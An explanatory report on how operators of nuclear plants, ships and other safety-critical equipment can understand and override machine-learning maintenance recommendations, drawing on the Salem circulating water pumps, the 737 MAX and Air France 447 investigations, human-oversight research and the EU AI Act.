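# Operator Override and Interpretability Requirements for Machine-Learning Maintenance Recommendations in Safety-Critical Systems

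## How machine learning enters maintenance decisions

A machine-learning maintenance recommendation is a diagnosis, forecast or proposed action that software derives from equipment measurements, using patterns in past records instead of rules written by an engineer. The absence of an alarm also counts, because it amounts to advice to leave the equipment alone. Engineers use such recommendations, or are preparing to, in nuclear plants, ships and other installations where the failure of a part can injure or kill people. The operator is the person in the organisation running the equipment who is responsible for the maintenance decision. Interpretability requirements are meant to ensure that the operator understands a recommendation well enough to notice when it is wrong. The operator also needs the authority and practical means to override a recommendation by rejecting, changing or suspending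 it.

### When to repair

The simplest maintenance policy, called run-to-failure, is to fix equipment only after it breaks. The ship classification society ABS, in its *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004), accepts this policy only where the risk of the failure is tolerable without any preventive work. Its example is a pressure gauge on a cooling line that also has a second, remote-reading gauge.

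Fixed-interval maintenance is the other extreme, in which technicians restore or replace a part at a set age, whatever its condition. This works for parts that wear out at a predictable age, but much complex machinery does not. ABS warns that, unless one age-related type of failure dominates, age limits do little or nothing for reliability, and an overhaul can even raise the failure rate by introducing a defective part or a reassembly mistake. American nuclear plants have nevertheless relied on fixed schedules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the labour-intensive inspections, tests, calibrations and replacements that plants carry out regardless of condition. Its case for changing this practice is largely financial, since the plants have to compete on the price of electricity.

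Under condition-based maintenance, technicians step in only when measurements show deterioration. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of when the deterioration will become a failure. ABS applies "predictive maintenance" to any task that looks for the onset of failure, while *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term for methods that forecast when a component is likely to fail. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about overrides, because an operator can't check a forecast by opening the machine, as they could a diagnosis.

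### How much warning there is

Both approaches depend on a stretch of time that reliability engineers call the P-F interval. P is the point at which someone can first detect the deterioration, and F is the point of functional failure, when the equipment stops doing what its users require of it. If inspections happen at intervals, the fault may appear just after one of them, so the warning that remains in the worst case is

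usable warning = P-F interval − inspection interval.

ABS gives the example of a six-month P-F interval and a monthly inspection, which leave five months to act. Its general rule is to inspect at intervals no longer than half the P-F interval, and more often if the failure is dangerous or the estimate is uncertain. Estimates are usually uncertain at first and improve with use. In another ABS example, weekly vibration tests on a group of pumps detect early faults several times, and the pumps keep running while scheduling delays hold up repairs for six to eight weeks. The P-F interval is then probably at least six weeks, so a test every three weeks is enough.

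Condition-based maintenance is not feasible everywhere. Oldfield, McMonies and Haig (2022), in *The future of condition based monitoring*, give three conditions, which they take from Mokashi, Wang and Vermar's *A study of reliability-centred maintenance in maritime operations* (2002):

- There is a clear, definable sign that failure is coming.
- The P-F interval is reasonably consistent from one occurrence to the next.
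- Staff or sensors can check the equipment at intervals shorter than the P-F interval.

Cheap sensors that record continuously have made the last condition easy to meet for many machines. Machine learning helps mostly with the first, by detecting a faint combination of signs earlier than a fixed alarm limit would, which moves P earlier. Software cannot make the interval consistent, because that depends on the failure itself. Oldfield and colleagues note that condition-based maintenance is ineffective where sudden shocks cause most of the damage.

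Remaining useful life is the estimated operating time left before a component stops meeting its requirement. It equals the whole P-F interval at point P and falls to zero at F.

### The circulating water pumps at Salem and Hope Creek

The best-documented example comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre whose researchers have worked for several years with PSEG Nuclear, which owns the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants. *Scalable Technologies Achieving Risk-Informed Condition-Based Predictive Maintenance Enhancing the Economic Performance* (Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) describes the early models, and two later reports cover explanation and user trust.

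The equipment is the circulating water system. Its large motor-driven pumps push cooling water through the condenser, where turbine steam turns back into water. Each of Salem's two reactor units has six pumps, which draw directly from the Delaware River through racks and moving screens that catch debris. Hope Creek has one unit with four pumps, fed from a cooling tower's basin. The plant has to reduce its output (a derate) if some pumps stop, and it shuts down (a trip) if more than half are unavailable.

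The most common problem at Salem is waterbox fouling. Grass and debris from the river collect in the waterbox, the chamber through which water enters the condenser tubes, and block the flow. With less water to carry away the heat, the water leaves warmer. The main signs are a larger temperature difference across the waterbox, a higher inlet pressure, a loss of condenser performance and usually a higher motor current, though the current occasionally falls. Sensors record the temperature difference, the motor current, the temperatures of the motor's windings and two bearings, and vibration.

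Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the system for demonstration in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. It suits that purpose because fouling is frequent. The 2023 data from Salem contain about 46,000 records of fouling but only 502 of a fault in the pump's diffuser, which turns the water's speed into pressure. Several other faults occurred once in more than a decade. Most dangerous faults in safety-critical equipment are probably rare too, so good results on fouling likely overstate how well machine learning would perform on them.

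The 2023 report also classes the system as non-safety-related, so the plant does not count on it to protect the reactor in an accident. A wrong recommendation about these pumps usually means lost electricity and repair costs, but the risk is not zero, as a 1994 event at Salem showed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Information Notice No. 94-90* (1994) reports that marsh grass clogged the intake screens of Salem Unit 1 on 7 April 1994 and pumps tripped in rapid succession until one was left. The control-room crew hurriedly reduced reactor power, let the reactor coolant get too cold, and then raised power until an automatic limit shut the reactor down. The emergency system that injects water into the reactor started twice. Brockman, who headed the NRC's incident response branch, reported the event to the International Atomic Energy Agency as Level 1, the lowest of seven levels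 on the international scale for nuclear events.

Grass was one of several causes. The NRC notice also describes thin staffing in the control room, a mismatch in the protection logic and relief valves that were already faulty. The pumps matter to safety indirectly, because losing them puts sudden demands on the people and equipment that protect the reactor. A model for slow fouling probably would not have helped much that morning, since the crew already knew about the grass and had reduced power because of it, and the final loss of pumps seems to have taken minutes. ABS considers a failure with a P-F interval of minutes or hours a poor candidate for condition monitoring.

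### From sensor to sign-off

A recommendation to clean one of Salem's waterboxes begins with measurement. The plant computer stores the pump signals once a minute, but staff measure the inlet pressure by hand. The model's inputs therefore lack one of the main signs of fouling, though someone at the plant may know the reading.

The next step turns raw signals into features, the quantities that the model uses. For the 2023 models, Walker and colleagues used hourly values and added the week of the year, to capture seasonal effects, and the age of the motor and pump. They left out vibration because the sensors were too new to have a useful history.

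The model diagnoses faults by comparing the features with labelled examples. The researchers used old work orders to estimate when each past fault began and ended, so the labels depend partly on what maintenance staff noticed and wrote down. The laboratory's display software, VIPER, runs three diagnostic models side by side and shows the majority result to a maintenance and diagnostics engineer, who can compare current readings with historical ones.

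If there is a fault, a forecast follows. The simplest kind extends a trend to a limit. For example, if the temperature difference has been rising by 0.1 °F a day and is 3 °F below the value at which the plant must act, a straight-line forecast gives a remaining useful life of 30 days. Real trends are less regular because load, weather and measurement error also affect the signal. VIPER shows its forecasts together with the operating logs because a sudden change may only mean that someone switched a pump off.

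Advice turns the diagnosis and forecast into a recommended action, such as cleaning the waterbox this week, inspecting it at the next planned outage, or continuing to run. People handle the steps that follow. The slides from a May 2026 NRC meeting, which open with Iyengar's *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (2026), include a plant workflow by Giancarlo Lenci of the diagnostics company Metroscope. In it, an alert is followed by triage, confirmation of the cause, an assessment of the risk, a work order and action in the field. Lenci describes this process as largely manual. He says engineers judge severity from experience and schedule work by calendar availability, and the trail of decisions is hard to audit. Metroscope has a commercial interest in this account because it sells software meant to improve on current practice, but the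 account is plausible.

Several people act along the way, often for different employers:

| Role | Part in the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer or software supplier | Provides equipment limits, models or both |
| Analyst at the plant or a monitoring centre | Reviews alerts, checks the diagnosis and passes on advice |
| Control-room staff | Know what the plant is doing and take the pump out of service |
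| Operator | Accepts, changes or rejects the advice and authorises the work |
| Technician | Takes hand readings, opens the equipment and carries out the repair |
| Person who releases the equipment | Confirms that the work is complete and signs the equipment back into service |

One person may fill two of these roles. Lenci's workflow leaves out the last role, which belongs in the chain because a repair can introduce a new fault.

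A case from the same slides shows why the handovers matter, because the software detected a symptom but someone at the machine had to find the cause. Analysts using software from the engineering company Curtiss-Wright saw the oil temperature of a support bearing rise by about 20 °F and asked the plant to check the oil cooler. The control system showed an oil pump running, but staff found that it had tripped shortly after starting, without an alarm. They started the other pump and the temperature dropped.

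### Wrong recommendations and misplaced reliance

A false alarm reports a fault where there is none. A missed fault occurs when the equipment is deteriorating but the model outputs "healthy" or nothing. A diagnosis that names the wrong fault combines the two errors. In one VIPER test case that Walker and colleagues describe, the pump had a diffuser fault, which two models identified and the third diagnosed as waterbox fouling. An operator with only the third model would have sent technicians to clean a waterbox while the diffuser got worse. In another case the fault was fouling, but two of the three models got it wrong, so the majority result was wrong too. Four hand-picked cases cannot establish an error rate, but they show that agreement between models does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

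The operator can also make mistakes. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe outcomes and imply no blame, since the operator may have had no way of knowing whether the recommendation was correct.

| Equipment | Model's output | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Fault | Repair in time | Under-reliance: the fault continues |
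| Faulty | Healthy (missed fault) | Over-reliance: the fault continues | Operator catches the fault |
| Sound | Fault (false alarm) | Over-reliance: needless work | Operator avoids needless work |
| Sound | Healthy | Equipment stays in service | Under-reliance: needless work |

Needless work is usually the less serious error, but the ABS warning about overhauls applies here too, because opening a sound machine exposes it to mistakes that would not otherwise happen.

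Some alarms do not fit neatly into the table. According to the NRC's official summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright told the May 2026 meeting that bad or unreliable instruments account for most of the alarms from the company's software. Such an alarm points to a real problem, but in the sensor rather than the pump. An operator who dismisses it entirely leaves a broken instrument in place, and the next recommendation will be based on its readings.

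### How widely plants use such advice

Parts of the nuclear industry already commonly use software that detects anomalies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) lists advanced pattern-recognition software among the tools in current use. At the May 2026 meeting, the vendor Metroscope said its diagnostic system was at more than 80 plants worldwide, a figure that does not separate nuclear plants from others. VIPER is at an earlier stage. Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER* page offers the software for licence, and the 2024 report mentions growing interest from nuclear plants but names none that relies on it for routine decisions. In shipping, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cite an earlier review with case studies from the shipping company Maersk and the engine maker Wärtsilä.

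Most of this software finds or diagnoses faults and leaves the decision to people, and the analysis is often done off-site. Oldfield and colleagues warn that off-site analysis can take away the operator's chance to override a decision, and insist that the operator keep the ability to do so. The stakes are likely to rise as monitoring moves from cooling pumps to equipment that protects the reactor. TerraPower, which aims to have its Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, online in 2030, told the NRC meeting that continuous monitoring could cover every valve in the plant, including the air-operated valves that are its main safety-related components. Maintenance engineers would use those data to schedule repairs.

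## Specifying what the operator must know and be able to do

The demand that operators remain able to override recommendations comes from an argument about the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. The Navy has few of these boats, they have little room for spare equipment, and the Vanguard class is running past its design life, so defects take up a growing share of the maintenance work. Oldfield and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Navy, stress that the engineers on board know their machinery well enough to sense when something is wrong. Most published maintenance models, by contrast, come from tests on one machine in isolation. On a submarine, a gearbox's vibration also depends on the rest of the drive train, the oil, and the temperature and humidity of the compartment. A model that ignores these influences may stop working without anyone noticing.

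The paper therefore asks that operators see how the model works and forms its recommendations, and that they have "the means and awareness" to override it. Awareness matters because an override control is of little use to an operator who doesn't know there is anything to reject.

### Three limits

The argument about emergencies depends on three limits. The physical limit is the point at which a component breaks. The regulatory limit is usually much lower, because engineers calculate it by applying a safety factor to the physical limit. The engineering limit typically lies between the two. It is how far an experienced engineer would push the equipment if there were a good reason, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that includes accepting some damage.

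An emergency can justify overriding a model's recommendation. If a submarine is in danger of sinking, the crew may have to put the boat's safety above the reactor plant's. A model built to the regulatory limit has no information about the wider danger, so its advice may be correct for the component but wrong for the boat.

The same conflict could arise at Salem. Suppose grass has stopped three of a unit's six circulating water pumps, and a model advises taking a fourth out of service because a bearing has reached its temperature limit. With four pumps out, the plant shuts down. An operator who has good reason to think the bearing will last another hour might keep the pump running while the control room lowers power gradually.

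The choice of limit matters for routine forecasts too. The straight-line forecast of 30 days for a fouling waterbox is the time until the trend reaches the value at which the plant must act. If the plant's engineers would tolerate another 2 °F for a short time, the same trend of 0.1 °F a day gives 50 days. Both figures are correct, but an operator deciding whether to postpone the cleaning needs to know which limit the displayed forecast uses.

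Oldfield and colleagues assume that developers would design maintenance models around the regulatory limit. That is likely for forecasts that run to a threshold, but less clear for diagnoses, which the Salem models learned from old work orders. The bigger weakness is that the argument relies on the operator's estimate of the engineering limit. Safety factors exist partly because nobody knows exactly where equipment will break, and someone under pressure to keep a plant running has a motive to guess high.

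### Checking the two air accidents

The paper's main evidence comes from flight control. It describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, as a case of AI that followed its rules and left the pilots no way to take manual control. According to the paper, the crew of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, followed faulty instructions from an automated aid. The official investigations support only part of each account.

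MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, new engines had changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to meet certification rules on control forces and to keep the handling so close to the older model's that pilots would need no simulator training. Because MCAS was not meant to keep pilots inside a regulatory limit, it illustrates the three limits poorly.

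The pilots also had some means of control. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the captain managed the aircraft's altitude by using the electric trim to cancel the nose-down movements. The first officer then took over and trimmed too little, and the aircraft descended while the force on the control column rose to 103 pounds. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault, used the stabiliser trim cut-off switches, and reached Jakarta.

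Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals and the training. In its safety assessment, Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation.

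The Air France 447 accident was almost the reverse of a case in which a system does not give up control. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) from BEA, the French investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes, the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the aircraft by hand. In less than a minute, their inputs took it outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. This complicates the argument that operators need the freedom to leave the envelope, since this crew had that freedom and did not understand their situation.

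The BEA investigation is also more cautious about the automated aid, a flight director whose display bars guide the pilot's steering. It concludes only that the bars, which vanished and reappeared several times, could have influenced the pilot. Investigators had to reconstruct the bars' positions because the flight recorder did not store them. A trade-press headline, AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), makes the pilot's obedience sound almost certain.

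Two less famous findings are more useful for maintenance. The aircraft's computers detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no clear message to the crew. The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the system treated as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. On at least two occasions, the pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose again.

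### What carries over to maintenance

Oldfield and colleagues concede that errors in control are more acute than errors in maintenance. A pilot may have only seconds to respond, while the operator of a fouling pump usually has days and can send someone to look. But they argue that both have the same weak point, the connection between engineer and machine. The best support for this is what happened on the ground in the Lion Air case, which they leave out.

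After speed and altitude warnings appeared on several flights, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21° too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, and that the US aviation regulator later revoked the shop's certificate. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the measured values, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

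After the next flight, the crew reported disagreeing speeds and altitudes. For those symptoms, the fault-finding manual called for leak tests and a visual inspection of the sensors, neither of which could reveal a biased reading. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have led to the right check. Boeing's certified design included this message on every aircraft, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT found that the missing message contributed to the engineer's failure to fix the fault.

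Undisclosed automation can therefore mislead maintenance staff as well as pilots. The same problem could arise by accident at a plant, for instance if a supplier's update raised an alarm threshold or suppressed a class of alerts and nobody told the operator.

The danger of depending on one sensor applies directly from the 737 MAX to the pump. The US regulator, the FAA (2022), put it first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing states that MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once per erroneous reading, and never commands more than the pilot can override with the control column. For the pump, the lesson is to look for a second source of evidence, because VIPER's majority vote gives no protection if all three models use the same faulty thermometer.

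Conflicts over authority take a different form in maintenance than in flight. The Lion Air captain and MCAS moved the same control surface in opposite directions. In maintenance, the operator may reject a recommendation after the planning system has already issued the work order, or disagree with a manufacturer that insists on its own limit. These disputes are slower, so a plant has time to settle in advance who makes the final decision.

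### Conditions for effective oversight

"Means and awareness" is a good start, but it says nothing about an operator who is exhausted or has a reason to look away. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a fuller account. They hold that a person can effectively reduce the risks of an AI system if, and only if, that person meets four conditions:

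- **Epistemic access:** The person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- **Causal power:** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Self-control:** The person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Lack of sleep can undermine this, and so can work so dull that anyone's attention would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

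Pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't count as causal power. The Lion Air captain had some causal power but too little epistemic access.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An operator who signs off a recommendation without any way to judge it is therefore not morally responsible for the result, though they may still be legally responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of drones, found a similar pattern in how people see their own role. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These are perceptions, so they do not show that a real choice would have made anyone better at preventing the crash.

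Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. Whoever writes the requirement for a pump must therefore specify the amount.

Two later papers make this easier, but they are not independent checks, because the psychologist Markus Langer is an author of all three. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also split the knowledge condition into three steps: the information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. On Air France 447, the stall warning at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot mentioned it. The information was available, so the pilots failed either to notice it or to interpret it correctly.

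Gaube and colleagues add that several people often share oversight. They tried out a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene on examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. Maintenance has the same risk, because an analyst, a control room and an operator may each assume that someone else has checked the sensor.

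*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) argues that motivation deserves more attention. In its workshops, four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants often rechecked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They asked for clear responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. The groups were small and marking tests is very different from maintenance, but an operator who has to redo every diagnosis would probably give up.

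### One recommendation or the whole model

To decide on a single override, an operator mostly needs to understand that one recommendation, such as why the model recommends cleaning this waterbox this week. Oldfield and colleagues ask for both this and an understanding of the whole model, which means knowing how it would respond to all the readings and faults it might encounter.

As Sterz and colleagues put it, a person can be ignorant of some things and still know enough to reduce the risk. For example, if a maintenance recommendation rests on a rising temperature difference, and the operator knows that a technician fitted a new thermometer yesterday, the operator has enough reason to hold the work order and check the thermometer, even without knowing how the model weighs its inputs. Similarly, the 737 MAX pilots didn't need MCAS's source code, but they did need to know that the system existed,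 what triggered it and how to stop it.

The operator still needs to know a few facts about the whole model, because they determine whether a particular recommendation deserves any weight. For example, the 2023 Salem models did not use vibration data, so a "healthy" output is not evidence that vibration is normal.

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people need such insight even when they can take control. In his view, they should know whether a sensor has failed or the system has misinterpreted good data. A failed sensor on the pump casts doubt on every recommendation that uses its data, and a technician can replace the sensor. A misinterpretation may affect other pumps whose sensors work.

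Herrmann also describes an operator who keeps a spare pump ready and ignores a replacement alert to learn whether the prediction was right. This may be sensible for a pump with a spare, but it would be reckless if the failure could injure someone.

Suspending the model, or changing its thresholds for every pump, requires a much better understanding of the whole system, but the operator does not need to have that understanding alone. Gaube and colleagues assign retraining and redesign to a separate layer of oversight, where developers look at performance across many cases. The operator needs a quick way to reach those developers.

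### Requirements for the pump

A requirement is testable if two observers of the same exercise would agree on whether the plant met it. The table restates the conditions above as testable requirements for the circulating water pump. The numbers are examples. Each plant would have to set its own according to how fast its faults develop and how much harm they could do, and the law may require more.

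| What the operator needs | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The operator understands the recommendation. | Within two minutes of seeing advice to clean a waterbox, the operator can name the main readings behind it, their age and the limit used in the forecast. |
| Range of validity | The operator is aware of the model's limitations. | Given ten prepared cases, the operator correctly identifies at least nine as inside or outside the model's range. One involves a fault with no training examples. |
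| What would change the advice | The model is transparent. | The operator can name one input whose correction would change the diagnosis, and one outside check that could count against it, such as a hand reading of inlet pressure. |
| Notice of advice | The system keeps the operator informed. | The operator receives every new, changed or withdrawn recommendation within an hour, with the reason. If a required signal stops, the display shows "no valid data" and never "healthy". |
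| Authority | A human makes the final decision. | For every shift, the plant's procedure names one person who may postpone the cleaning or order an extra inspection without the supplier's consent. |
| Time | The operator has enough time to decide. | Advice about fouling arrives at least five days before the last date on which the plant can still arrange the cleaning. |
| Working means | The software has an override function. | In a trial, a rejection puts the matching work order on hold within ten minutes. The operator can also create an inspection order while the model's output is "healthy". |

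The requirement about outside checks is especially useful at Salem, where the model doesn't have the hand-measured inlet pressure. The operator has to know whom to ask for that reading, because a normal value would be evidence against fouling, though not proof.

The time requirement needs some arithmetic:

time to decide = remaining useful life − time needed to arrange and do the work.

If the forecast gives 30 days and the cleaning takes 10 days to arrange and carry out, the operator has 20 days to decide. If the fouling then speeds up from 0.1 to 0.2 °F a day, the 30 days shrink to 15 and the operator has only 5 days to decide. A plant should test this requirement against the fastest fouling in its records. Some faults will develop too quickly to leave time for a decision, and those need a procedure agreed in advance.

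The operator must be able to make two kinds of override. A deferral override postpones or cancels maintenance that the model advised. An added-maintenance override orders work that the model did not advise. Software that offers only "accept" and "reject" buttons next to each alert does not support the second kind, because a fault the model misses produces no alert.

Passing the first three tests would not prove that operators catch errors. Someone can recite the evidence for a diagnosis and still fail to see that it is wrong, and Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. The tests are still worth doing because an operator who can't name the evidence for a diagnosis is poorly placed to question it.

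Self-control and fitting intentions are harder to specify, but a plant can check the working conditions that affect them. It can limit the number of alerts each person handles per shift and avoid rewarding operators solely for keeping pumps in service. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let bad advice through because they fear having no good explanation. A plant could ask for the same short written reason whether the operator accepts or rejects the advice, so that operators can't avoid paperwork by agreeing with the model.

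## Finding which rules and guidance apply

A plant can set most of the numbers in its own requirements, but the law may impose a minimum. Which law applies depends on the country, the equipment, what the supplier sells the model for and sometimes the company that uses it. The European Union's AI Act is the main law that expressly requires both interpretable output and a way to override it, though it probably covers fewer maintenance models than its wording suggests. In aviation, nuclear power and railways, older rules about who is responsible for maintenance usually matter more, and they apply whether or not anyone consulted a model.

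### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a system that recommends pump maintenance, the provider is usually the software supplier, and the deployer is the company that employs the operator.

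Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight arrangements. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly oblige a provider to attach an explanation to every recommendation.

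Article 14 deals with human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies in its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
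- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The article identifies automation bias as a particular concern in systems that give people recommendations. The right to disregard an output clearly covers an operator who defers maintenance the model recommended. It also covers an operator who orders maintenance the model did not recommend, but only if a "healthy" result counts as an output, as it should. Stopping the system is also complicated, because switching off the pump model leaves the pump running with less monitoring. A safe state would therefore have to include a substitute, such as more frequent hand readings.

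Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative, which matters at a plant whose own sensors feed the model. Employers must also inform the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

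None of these articles sets a measurable threshold for compliance. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many wrong recommendations they must catch or how to measure this. A provider could cite a "reject" button and a page about automation bias in the manual as evidence of compliance, and an inspector would have little basis for judging whether they are enough.

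Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, since the Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an officially published "harmonised" standard. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They have published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and are still developing the rest.

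Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even for systems that are not high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, softened this duty and clarified that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A plant could probably comply by running a short course, even if operators still couldn't spot a faulty sensor afterward.

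### When a maintenance model is high-risk

A maintenance model can be high-risk if it is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure or of a regulated product. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for matters unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, qualify only if their failure would endanger health and safety.

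Whether a model is high-risk therefore depends heavily on how the supplier describes it. A supplier could sell the same fouling model to save money or to prevent accidents, and only preventing accidents is a safety function. But marketing alone can't take a model out of the high-risk class, because the classification also depends on the consequences of failure.

#### Critical infrastructure

For infrastructure, the most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission published it in May, before the amendment, but the amendment's new definition largely follows the same reasoning. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret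 the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

On the draft's reading, a system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

- It is a safety component.
- It helps to run critical digital services, road traffic or a utility that provides water, gas, heat or power.
- The company using it is one that a member state has formally identified as a "critical entity".

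Under the last condition, the same software can be high-risk at one water company and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The supplier may not know which customers have this status, because they don't have to disclose it. A customer can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchase contract.

The draft is hard to apply to maintenance because its general test and its examples support different conclusions. The list of safety functions includes detecting a need for maintenance when failing to carry it out may directly lead to physical harm, and one illustration is a system that detects worn parts. Yet both of the draft's predictive-maintenance examples, for roads and for gas pipelines, fall outside the high-risk class. The Commission excludes the gas system because the existing safety systems keep working independently.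 It excludes the road model because the model "merely helps prevent failures" and is one precaution among several.

The most sensible way to reconcile these passages is to consider what else would prevent the accident. The European Commission advises taking account of any backup that directly protects the infrastructure. If a pipeline has independent pressure protection and regular inspections, a missed prediction may do no harm. If the operator has replaced the inspections with the model, the model is the main safeguard and the argument for excluding it fails. A plant that starts to rely more heavily on a model could therefore change the model's legal status, even if the software stays the same.

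Not every example fits this reading. The draft treats a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes the system as an addition not needed to manage the bridge. In its online list of examples, the European Commission considers a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages not high-risk, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not missed faults.

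Leaving the decision to a person does not reliably exempt a system either. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but according to the draft, a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role and is not preparatory. In the grid example, however, the Commission counts the system's limited role, which is only to add to the control centre's options, in its favour. Companies whose models advise on dangerous equipment should probably not rely on human review alone to argue that they are exempt.

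The Act does not govern how Salem, in New Jersey, maintains its circulating water pumps, but a European nuclear plant might use a similar fouling model. The draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production because the underlying infrastructure law leaves nuclear matters to other legislation. It says "electricity components" of nuclear plants could be included, but does not specify whether a condenser's cooling pump is one. Even if it is, the fouling model would probably not be a safety component, since separate systems protect the reactor. A model that alone determines when technicians inspect a high-pressure steam pipe at a gas-fired station would be much more likely to count as a safety component.

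#### Regulated products

The product route covers equipment such as lifts, pressure vessels, machinery, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The model must be a safety component of the product or itself a product, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the outside-assessment condition can be met even if the manufacturer may avoid that assessment by applying harmonised standards.

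This part of the draft is less favourable to suppliers of maintenance software. Its list of safety functions includes detecting wear in parts whose failure may hurt people, and it does not require the protection to be direct. It counts false negatives, drift and late outputs as malfunctions, and leaving a product in an unsafe state as a form of danger. Software that a supplier sells separately, as an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify. It remains unclear whether a plant-wide analytics platform that reads data from hundreds of machines by different makers is a "component" of any of them.

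### Which date applies

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to two dates, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 will not apply directly in several sectors that matter for maintenance.

| Type of system | Do Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift, pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres | Yes, though the Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14 where product law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
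| Safety component of machinery | No; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an aircraft or train | No; the requirements come through aviation or rail law | Depends on those rules |
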